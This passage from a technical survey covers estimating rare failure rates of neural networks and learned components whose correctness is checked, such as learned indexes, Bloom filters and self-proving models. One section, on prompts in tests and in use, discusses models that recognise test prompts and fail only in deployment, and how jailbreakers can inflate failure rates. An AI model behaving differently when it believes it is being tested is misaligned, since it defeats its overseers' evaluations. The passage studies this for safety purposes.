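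ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and we estimate from a rough argument about its structure that its average output is 0. If it then outputs 1 on 100 tested inputs, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects only those 100 inputs out of about a million, so its estimate is about 0.0001. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects that there is a short explanation for this, and the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer.

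A simple example makes the conjecture more plausible. Suppose a network takes 100 yes/no inputs, but only the first ten affect its answer, and it answers yes on about 49% of all input combinations. Distinguishing 49% from 50% takes about 10,000 random samples. Given which inputs matter, an estimator can compute the exact percentage by checking all 1,024 combinations of those ten.

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not by itself solve the problem of rare failures. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁹ and the budget is 10,000 runs, sampling has a standard error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. An estimator that always returned zero would be off by only 10⁻⁹, so it would meet the accuracy condition. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. The training scheme relies on this hope,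 not on the matching principle itself.

### Results and objections

ARC's results so far mostly concern random objects. One algorithm estimates the probability that a random direction lies in all of several random halfspaces. It adds the halfspaces one at a time, and after each it replaces the combined membership rule with the best low-degree polynomial approximation. With 100 dimensions and a budget of 10,000 samples, the polynomial has degree 2. ARC reports that the algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice.

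For networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, an algorithm called cumulant propagation calculates the mean, variance and higher-order statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 paper in which this method can outperform sampling on wide random networks, including on some rare events. For trained networks, ARC reported substantial progress towards an algorithm, but not a finished one, and only for two-layer networks in which training changes just the second layer. None of these results covers a trained transformer.

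The main obstacle is finding the explanation, even when one is known to exist. A later update from ARC, which gives only its author's views, raises an objection from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its input-output behaviour. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, no efficient analysis of the finished network would reveal the algorithm's structure.

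ARC's reply is to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it is added to the weights. According to one version of the principle, the explanation can always be built alongside the network in about the time training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense compared with the harm of a catastrophe.

The reply avoids the objection because the observer sees more than the finished weights, but it remains a conjecture. It also does not help someone who has only the finished weights, such as the user of a downloaded model. In the update, ARC concedes that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into an explanation, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC also still needs a precise definition of the outputs to avoid, which it calls the most neglected part of the programme.

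Even a perfect analysis of the network cannot show what users will ask, so ARC accepts that the input distribution has to be estimated from data. It argues that training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, but that nobody has chosen the inputs to deceive them, except possibly through data poisoning. One could therefore fit a distribution to samples of real inputs and calculate the network's failure probability under it.

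In the earlier example, a system fails when a Gaussian disturbance exceeds 4.75 standard deviations. If only the mean is unknown, 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the one-in-a-million failure probability to within about 5%, even though they will probably include no failures. But the estimate depends on the assumed standard deviation and on the disturbance remaining Gaussian far beyond the observed data. ARC says it has spent very little time on real data so far.

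### Prompts in tests and prompts in use

All these methods estimate the probability of failure under a specified prompt distribution, and the mathematically convenient distributions are very unlike real use. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, and RARETRAP's prompts are strings of tokens near random points. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which Eshra and colleagues mention, is more realistic. It estimates how often models misbehave in conversations like those in deployment, but it is less precise when the behaviour is very rare.

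The density-ratio inequality shows how much a mismatch between the test distribution and the prompts in use can matter. If jailbreakers make the failing prompts a million times as common as they were in the test distribution, a failure rate of one in a billion rises to one in a thousand. An estimate that is accurate for the test distribution may therefore give no useful bound on failures in use.

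A model that can tell tests from real use can create another mismatch between the two. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that advanced language models can often recognise test prompts, and that some mention this in their written reasoning. If a model also behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test prompts may under-represent the inputs on which it fails, even if they cover the same topics as real conversations.

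Suppose a model never fails on prompts that it classifies as tests, and fails on one in 1,000 of those it classifies as real use. It classifies 90% of real prompts as real use, but only one in 10,000 test prompts. Its failure rate is then 9 in 10,000 in use, which is 9,000 times its rate of one in 10 million in testing. The density-ratio inequality still holds, with σ at most 1/9,000, but using it would require the tester to know how well the model separates the two kinds of prompt.

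Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure probability under a distribution broad enough to give some weight to every prompt that could occur in deployment. A model that behaves badly only in deployment would then have a small but positive failure probability. They note that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be so demanding that the model could not meet it by accident on strange prompts.

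Failure probabilities could be extremely small. If each of 20 tokens is drawn uniformly from the 48,262 in the models' vocabulary, any particular prompt has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴. An estimator would have to distinguish that number from zero to rule out a single failing prompt, which an attacker could repeat at will. No one has checked these estimators on a language model at probabilities below about 10⁻⁹. A distribution closer to real text would make plausible prompts more likely, but the probability of any one prompt would still fall exponentially with its length.

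## Average speed or success with correctness on every input

An attacker needs only one failing prompt, and no estimator can rule one out. Some systems avoid this problem by checking every guess from a learned component before acting on it. If the check is reliable, a bad guess wastes time or leaves a question unanswered but doesn't produce a wrong answer. The input distribution then affects only how fast the system is or how often it succeeds.

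### Learned indexes

A database often keeps its keys, such as customer numbers or timestamps, in a sorted array and has to find the position of a given key. Binary search compares the key with the middle entry, discards half the array and repeats. On a billion keys, this takes about 30 lookups. A learned index replaces most of them with a prediction:

1. A model fitted to the array predicts the key's position.
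2. The index reads one entry some distance before the predicted position and one the same distance after it. Because the array is sorted, these two entries show whether the key lies between them.
3. If it does, a binary search of that window finds the exact position. If not, the index falls back on a binary search of the whole array.

If the prediction is within 100 positions of the truth, the last search takes about 8 lookups. If the model is useless, finding the answer takes a few more lookups than the usual 30, but the answer is still correct.

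Zeighami and Shahabi (2023), in *On Distribution Dependent Sub-Logarithmic Query Time of Learned Indexing*, assume that the n keys are independent draws from a density on the unit interval that stays between two positive constants ρ₁ and ρ₂. They prove that a learned index using about as much memory as a conventional one then needs on the order of log log n operations per query on average, compared with log n for binary search. The upper limit ρ₂ is the density cap from smoothed analysis, with the uniform distribution as base measure and σ = 1/ρ₂.

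The double logarithm is easiest to see when the distribution is known. Among n independent keys, the number below a given value rarely differs from its expectation by much more than √n, so the index can narrow the search to a window of about that size. The keys inside the window are again independent draws, so the index can repeat the step there. With Zeighami and Shahabi's constants, four steps shrink a billion positions to about 78,000, then 620, 50 and 14, while four steps of binary search would leave 62 million.

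When k positions remain, the key lies outside the predicted window with probability of order 1/log k, and the fallback search then takes about log k lookups. Each level therefore adds only a constant to the average number of lookups, and the worst case stays of order log n.

If the distribution is unknown, the index approximates it at every level with a staircase function fitted to the data. The memory required grows in proportion to ρ₂/ρ₁. Slightly more memory makes the average query time constant. For a million keys with a density of at most 1, a table of about 4 million equal intervals predicts every position to within 21 places, with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁶.

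The average in these theorems is over the keys in the array, not the queries. The bound holds for any query chosen without looking at the array. A user who can see the array could pick the slowest query, but the search would still take only on the order of log n steps.

Zeighami and Shahabi tested the theory on six real data sets, including 714 million web-server timestamps and 200 million Facebook user IDs. They didn't know the true densities, so they tried several values of the constants. On five of the data sets, query time grew as predicted even with both the density limit and the ratio ρ₂/ρ₁ set to 1. The sixth, a set of 800 million map locations, needed values of up to 10 and 20. Its keys come from a curve that maps two-dimensional locations to one dimension, which can cause sharp jumps in density. An earlier benchmark by Ryan Marcus and colleagues had found that conventional indexes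 beat learned ones on this data set, so the density condition does seem to separate data sets that suit learned indexes from those that don't.

The evidence is limited because Zeighami and Shahabi drew random subsets of each data set, which makes the keys nearly i.i.d., and because they counted memory operations instead of measuring time. They also describe learned indexes as faster by orders of magnitude, but on 800 million keys a learned index can reduce the number of lookups by at most a factor of about 30, since binary search needs only 30 and every index needs at least one.

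### When the data change

New keys make the model outdated even if their distribution stays the same. *Theoretical Analysis of Learned Database Operations under Distribution Shift through Distribution Learnability* (Zeighami and Shahabi, 2024) proves that after k insertions of i.i.d. keys, any fixed model has an expected error of at least √k/4 positions on some query. After a million insertions, this lower bound is 250 positions. The database can retrain the model, but retraining adds to the time insertions take.

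Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the distributions of any two keys. For densities between two positive constants, queries and insertions both take an average time of order

log log n + log(δn)

For a billion keys, with logarithms to base 2 and constants left out, this comes to about 5 with no shift, 15 at δ = 10⁻⁶, 25 at δ = 0.001 and 35 at δ = 1, compared with 30 for binary search. A shift of a tenth of a percentage point can therefore remove most of the advantage, and a complete shift removes all of it. In experiments that Zeighami and Shahabi cite, learned indexes also ran slower than conventional ones after the data changed, though the search results stay exact in all these cases.

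This depends on being able to correct the prediction quickly. Databases also use models to estimate how many records match a query when planning how to answer it. A local search can't turn this estimate into the exact count, so a bad model makes the number wrong rather than slow to compute.

### Learned Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a compact summary of a set, such as a list of dangerous web addresses. It correctly classifies every member of the set, but it also classifies a small share of other inputs as members. These errors are called false positives. In an ordinary Bloom filter, their share depends on random hash functions, and a false-positive rate of 1% applies to every non-member chosen without knowledge of those functions.

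Tim Kraska and colleagues proposed a learned version in 2018. A classifier first predicts whether an address is on the list. If it predicts yes, the system returns yes. Otherwise, a small ordinary Bloom filter checks the address. This backup filter stores every listed address that the classifier misses, so the system still returns yes for every listed address, whatever the queries are.

Unlike the false negative rate, the false positive rate depends on the query distribution, because the classifier wrongly accepts the same addresses every time. Suppose it wrongly accepts 0.5% of harmless addresses in a test and the backup filter adds another 0.5%. The total false positive rate is about 1% if the queries in use resemble the test. If the addresses that the classifier wrongly accepts become 100 times as common, the total rises to about 50%. A user who sends only such addresses gets a false positive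 every time. A learned filter is therefore safe where a false positive only triggers a slower check, but not where it blocks a user.

### Predictions that affect irreversible decisions

An index can search again after a bad prediction, but many decisions can't be undone. Algorithms for these cases limit the harm from a bad prediction. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures based on the ratio of the algorithm's cost to the lowest cost possible in hindsight. Consistency is the worst ratio when the prediction is exact, and robustness is the worst ratio over all possible predictions.

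The running example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule can cost up to twice the optimum. Suppose a model forecasts the length of the season, and the skier buys on day 50 if the forecast is at least 100 days and on day 200 otherwise.

- If the forecast is long and correct, the skier pays 49 + 100 = 149 instead of 100.
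- If the forecast is long but the season ends on day 50, the skier pays 149 instead of 50.
- If the forecast is short but the season lasts 200 days or more, the skier pays 299 instead of 100.

The cost is at most 1.5 times the optimum when the forecast is on the right side of 100 days, and at most 3 times otherwise. The average of these two bounds is below 2 if the forecast is right more than two-thirds of the time, so whether to use the forecast depends on the distribution. The factor of 3 holds for every distribution. Zhao and colleagues don't count better average performance alone as a guarantee of this kind.

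### Algorithms chosen from samples

Many problems have several correct algorithms, and which one is fastest depends on the inputs. An operator can run all of them on past inputs and keep the one with the lowest average running time. This is ERM with algorithms in place of classifiers and running time as the loss. Rishi Gupta and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2017 that the number of samples this needs is of order

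(B/ε)² · (d + ln(1/δ))

where B is the longest possible running time, ε the permitted excess in average running time, 1 − δ the confidence and d the pseudo-dimension of the family of algorithms. For B = 60 seconds, ε = 1 second, d = 10 and 95% confidence, this is about 47,000 past inputs, ignoring constants. The bound requires i.i.d. inputs. After a distribution shift, the chosen algorithm may be slow, but it is still correct.

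Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Programming*, extend the idea to all correct programs up to a given length. They compare the average running time without any samples to the average when the distribution is known. In the earlier example of 100 boxes, these averages were 50.5 and 6 boxes opened. If the operator knows that one particular box holds the prize 90% of the time, but not which one, the majority result of three past games identifies it 97% of the time and brings the average down to about 7. If the operator picks the wrong box as the favourite, the search takes longer but still finds the prize.

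For programs of at most ℓ bits, m samples bring the average running time to within

B · √((ℓ + 1) · ln 2 / (2m))

of what an operator who knew the distribution could guarantee. The operator never has to learn the distribution itself, which would take far too many samples for most kinds of input. But the bound is still demanding. For programs of up to 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, getting within 1% of B takes about 28 million samples.

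Koganti and colleagues gave a language model 64 training instances from each distribution and had it write a specialised solver. With 64 samples, the bound applies only to programs of at most 22 characters, so it can't explain the results. The better evidence comes from tests on 500 fresh instances for each of 21 artificial distributions and on problems used in PACE, a programming competition. On the PACE problems, the specialised solvers ran 75 to 125 times faster than released competition programs for one problem, 80 to 96 times faster for another, and over 34,000 times faster for a third.

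Koganti and colleagues report that these solvers found valid solutions, though on some instances they were modestly worse than the best ones. The largest speed-up is over programs from a track that requires optimal solutions, so part of it may come from solving an easier problem. Their theory assumes that every candidate program is correct, but the experiments only measure how often the generated programs are correct. An operator can restore a guarantee by checking each output and running a general solver when the check fails. It's easy to check that a solution satisfies all the constraints, but often hard to check that no better one exists.

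Developing the specialised solver also takes computing time. If writing and testing it takes 10 hours of computation and it saves one second per instance, it must solve 36,000 instances to make up that time.

### Optimisers with a certified worst case

Gradient descent minimises a function by repeatedly moving downhill. The step size determines how far each move goes, and a momentum term adds part of the previous move. An engineer who solves many similar problems, such as one every few milliseconds to control a machine, can use past problems to learn a step size and momentum value for each iteration. But step sizes that suit those problems can make the method diverge on others.

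Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, train an algorithm's step sizes and momentum values for average performance and a worst-case guarantee. For any choice of these values, a separate optimisation problem computes the worst result after a fixed number of iterations over a class of functions, such as all convex functions with a given limit on curvature. The size of this problem doesn't depend on the number of variables in the original one. Training adds a penalty based on the worst case to the average loss, so the learned values are fast on typical problems and provably safe on the rest of the class.

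For example, on the one-variable function hz²/2, a gradient step of size α multiplies the distance from the minimum by |1 − αh|. Suppose the curvature h can be anything from 0.1 to 1, but is 0.1 in all the training problems.

| Step sizes | Distance left at h = 0.1 | Worst case for h from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, once | 0% | 900% |
| 1.82, twice | 67% | 67% |
| 5, then 1.1 | 45% | 69% |

A single step of 10 solves the training problems exactly but does very badly at h = 1. Steps of 5 and 1.1 do much better than two equal steps on the training problems, and almost as well in the worst case. At h = 1, the step of 5 alone would quadruple the distance, but the next step divides it by ten. Sambharya and colleagues' method can find such combinations because it certifies the result of the whole run, not of each step.

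Each experiment used only ten training instances, although every problem had at least 500 variables. Ten were enough because the method learns only a few numbers per iteration. In most of the examples, the certificate covers every possible value of the parameters that vary between problems. It requires the function to belong to the stated class, which an engineer can often prove from the formula, whereas nobody can prove that future problems will be independent draws from the training distribution.

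### Correcting a program that is usually right

For some functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be made right on every input with high probability. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced this method, called self-correction, in 1990. It applies to linear functions over a finite group, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), where + might be addition modulo a fixed number.

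Suppose a program P should compute f(x) = 7x modulo 101 but is wrong on five of the 101 inputs, including x = 20. We compute f(20) as follows.

1. Pick r at random from 0 to 100.
2. Run P on 20 + r and on r, and take P(20 + r) − P(r) modulo 101.
3. Repeat with fresh values of r and take the most common result.

For r = 50, if the program P is right on both inputs, it returns f(70) = 86 and f(50) = 47, and 86 − 47 = 39 is the correct value of f(20). Both r and 20 + r are uniformly random, so P is wrong on each with probability about 5%. The two inputs are related, but the chance that P is wrong on at least one is still at most 10%. The majority answer from 25 repetitions is then wrong with probability below 2 in 10 million. Nine repetitions are enough to get below one in a thousand.

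The argument is the same for every x, so it needs no assumption about the users' inputs. Even a user who sends only the five bad inputs gets correct answers, because the algorithm never relies on what P returns for the input it was sent. The algorithm chooses the distribution of its own queries, so the 5% error rate only has to hold under the uniform distribution, which an operator can sample from. If the operator knows the correct answers for the tests, sixty random tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that P is wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

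The method works as long as P is wrong on fewer than a quarter of inputs, since each repetition is then right more than half the time. P must also be a fixed function, because a program that stored earlier queries could subtract r from 20 + r to recover the input, 20, and adapt its errors to it.

Low-degree polynomials over a finite field have a similar structure. If f has degree at most 3 and the field has more than four elements, then

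f(x) = 4f(x + r) − 6f(x + 2r) + 4f(x + 3r) − f(x + 4r)

Here a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs gives a wrong result at most 20% of the time, and a majority vote again removes most of the remaining errors. Functions of this kind that are easy on average are therefore nearly as easy in the worst case.

Nobody knows such an identity for recognising animals in photographs or answering customers' questions. Randomised smoothing also generates its own queries, but it shows only that a label is stable, not that it is correct.

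### Checking an answer instead of computing it

Other functions have no such identity, but their answers are much easier to check than to find. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. His method picks a random vector v of zeros and ones and compares A(Bv) with Cv, which takes about three million operations. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides agree with a probability of at most 1/2. After 20 checks, a wrong C survives with a probability below one in a million. A learned system that guessed matrix products could therefore be wrong often, and these checks would still catch almost every wrong product.

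An interactive proof generalises this check. A verifier, which is an efficient program, questions a prover and then accepts or rejects the claim that y is the correct answer to x. It has two properties:

- Completeness: some honest prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer.
- Soundness: if the answer is wrong, no prover can make the verifier accept with a probability above a small number s.

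In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to act as the prover in an interactive proof. A model is β-self-proving if, for an input drawn from a stated distribution, it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β. Its answers are then correct with probability at least β − s under that distribution, where s is the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

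The success rate β depends on the input distribution, but the soundness error s does not. The soundness proof is based on the verifier's code and covers every input and every prover, including one with unlimited computing power that has read the code. The only probability in the proof comes from random choices during the interaction. Distribution shift can make a self-proving model fail to prove its answers more often, but it can't raise the verifier's chance of accepting a wrong answer above s. If the model fails to prove 4% of its answers in testing, the density-ratio inequality allows a failure rate of up to 40% in use at σ = 0.1. Users would notice such an increase because the verifier reports every rejection.

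Users can weaken soundness by retrying. If s is 1% and a user asks for new proofs of a wrong answer until one passes, the chance of acceptance within 100 tries can reach 63%. Requiring the model to pass three independent rounds of verification lowers s to one in a million.

### Training a model to prove its answers

In transcript learning, one of two training methods that Amit and colleagues propose, the model imitates conversations in which the verifier accepted. These can come from an honest prover, if an efficient one exists. Otherwise, it may be possible to choose a solution first and then construct a problem that it solves. For example, it is hard to factor p − 1 for a given large prime p, but easy to multiply known primes together, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. The success rate will carry over only if the constructed problems resemble those the model meets in use.

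The other method is reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. The model generates an answer and a proof, and training reinforces them only if the verifier accepts. This method needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed sometimes, because otherwise it has nothing to learn from. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning converges under a concavity assumption that neural networks generally don't satisfy. They leave open whether the reinforcement method converges.

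They tested both methods on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof consists of two integers a and b. The claimed divisor y is correct if it divides both inputs and

a·x₁ + b·x₂ = y

because every common divisor of x₁ and x₂ then also divides y. For 252 and 198, the answer 18 has the proof 4 and −5, since 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The wrong answer 9 divides both numbers but has no proof, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. Here s is zero.

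The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters. The table gives its results on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the last row, the training transcripts also contained the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the two integers. Including more steps raised the success rate, and the models also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than the transcripts showed. Learning from verifier feedback took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning.

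Learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A rejection is weak evidence of an error. After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of answers, and about 97% of those were correct. This is no problem for greatest common divisors, because Euclid's algorithm can quickly compute the correct answer whenever the verifier rejects one. In a task without such a fallback, many answers would be probably right but unproved.

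The experiment shows that the idea works on a task that ordinary software already solves perfectly. Amit and colleagues also trained a model for this task alone, whereas a general model would have to learn to satisfy many verifiers. Verifier feedback has since become common in training large language models, but the reward often comes from comparing the output with a known answer, which is not available when a user asks a new question. A model trained this way may be more accurate on average, but its users have no means of checking its answers.

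### Tasks that have a verifier

*Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) gives the classical result that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size. But the honest prover may need exponential time, and we can't expect a trained model to replace it.

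Verification is practical when the prover is efficient too. Amit and colleagues describe protocols for computations that split into many parallel parts with few successive stages. The verifier's running time is nearly proportional to the input size, and the prover's is polynomial. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) covers matrix problems. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof. Many planning problems need no separate proof because a program can check the solution directly, for example by checking a timetable for conflicts.

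All these tasks have a precise definition of a correct answer, unlike giving advice or labelling photographs when the label depends on human judgement. A learned verifier is not a substitute for such a definition, because its own error rate depends on the input distribution and a prover may find inputs that fool it.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a human verifier who questions a language model about its claim and checks selected details. The verifier needs a known chance of finding an error, whatever the model replies. In the paper's example, an organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If one of 50 requirements is violated, each random check has only a 2% chance of finding it, and reaching a 95% chance takes 149 checks, so checking all 50 would be quicker. Random checks save work only when an error shows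 up in many places, so many interactive proofs first rewrite the claim to spread any error.

People also make mistakes while checking. If the organiser misjudges 1% of checks and rejects the schedule at the first apparent conflict, a flawless schedule passes all 149 checks only 22% of the time. Zhang and colleagues derive the numbers of checks that keep both kinds of error below chosen limits, given bounds on how often a check misses an error and how often the person misjudges a check. They have not measured these rates in people. In their simulations, a second language model acted as the verifier, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models but not others.
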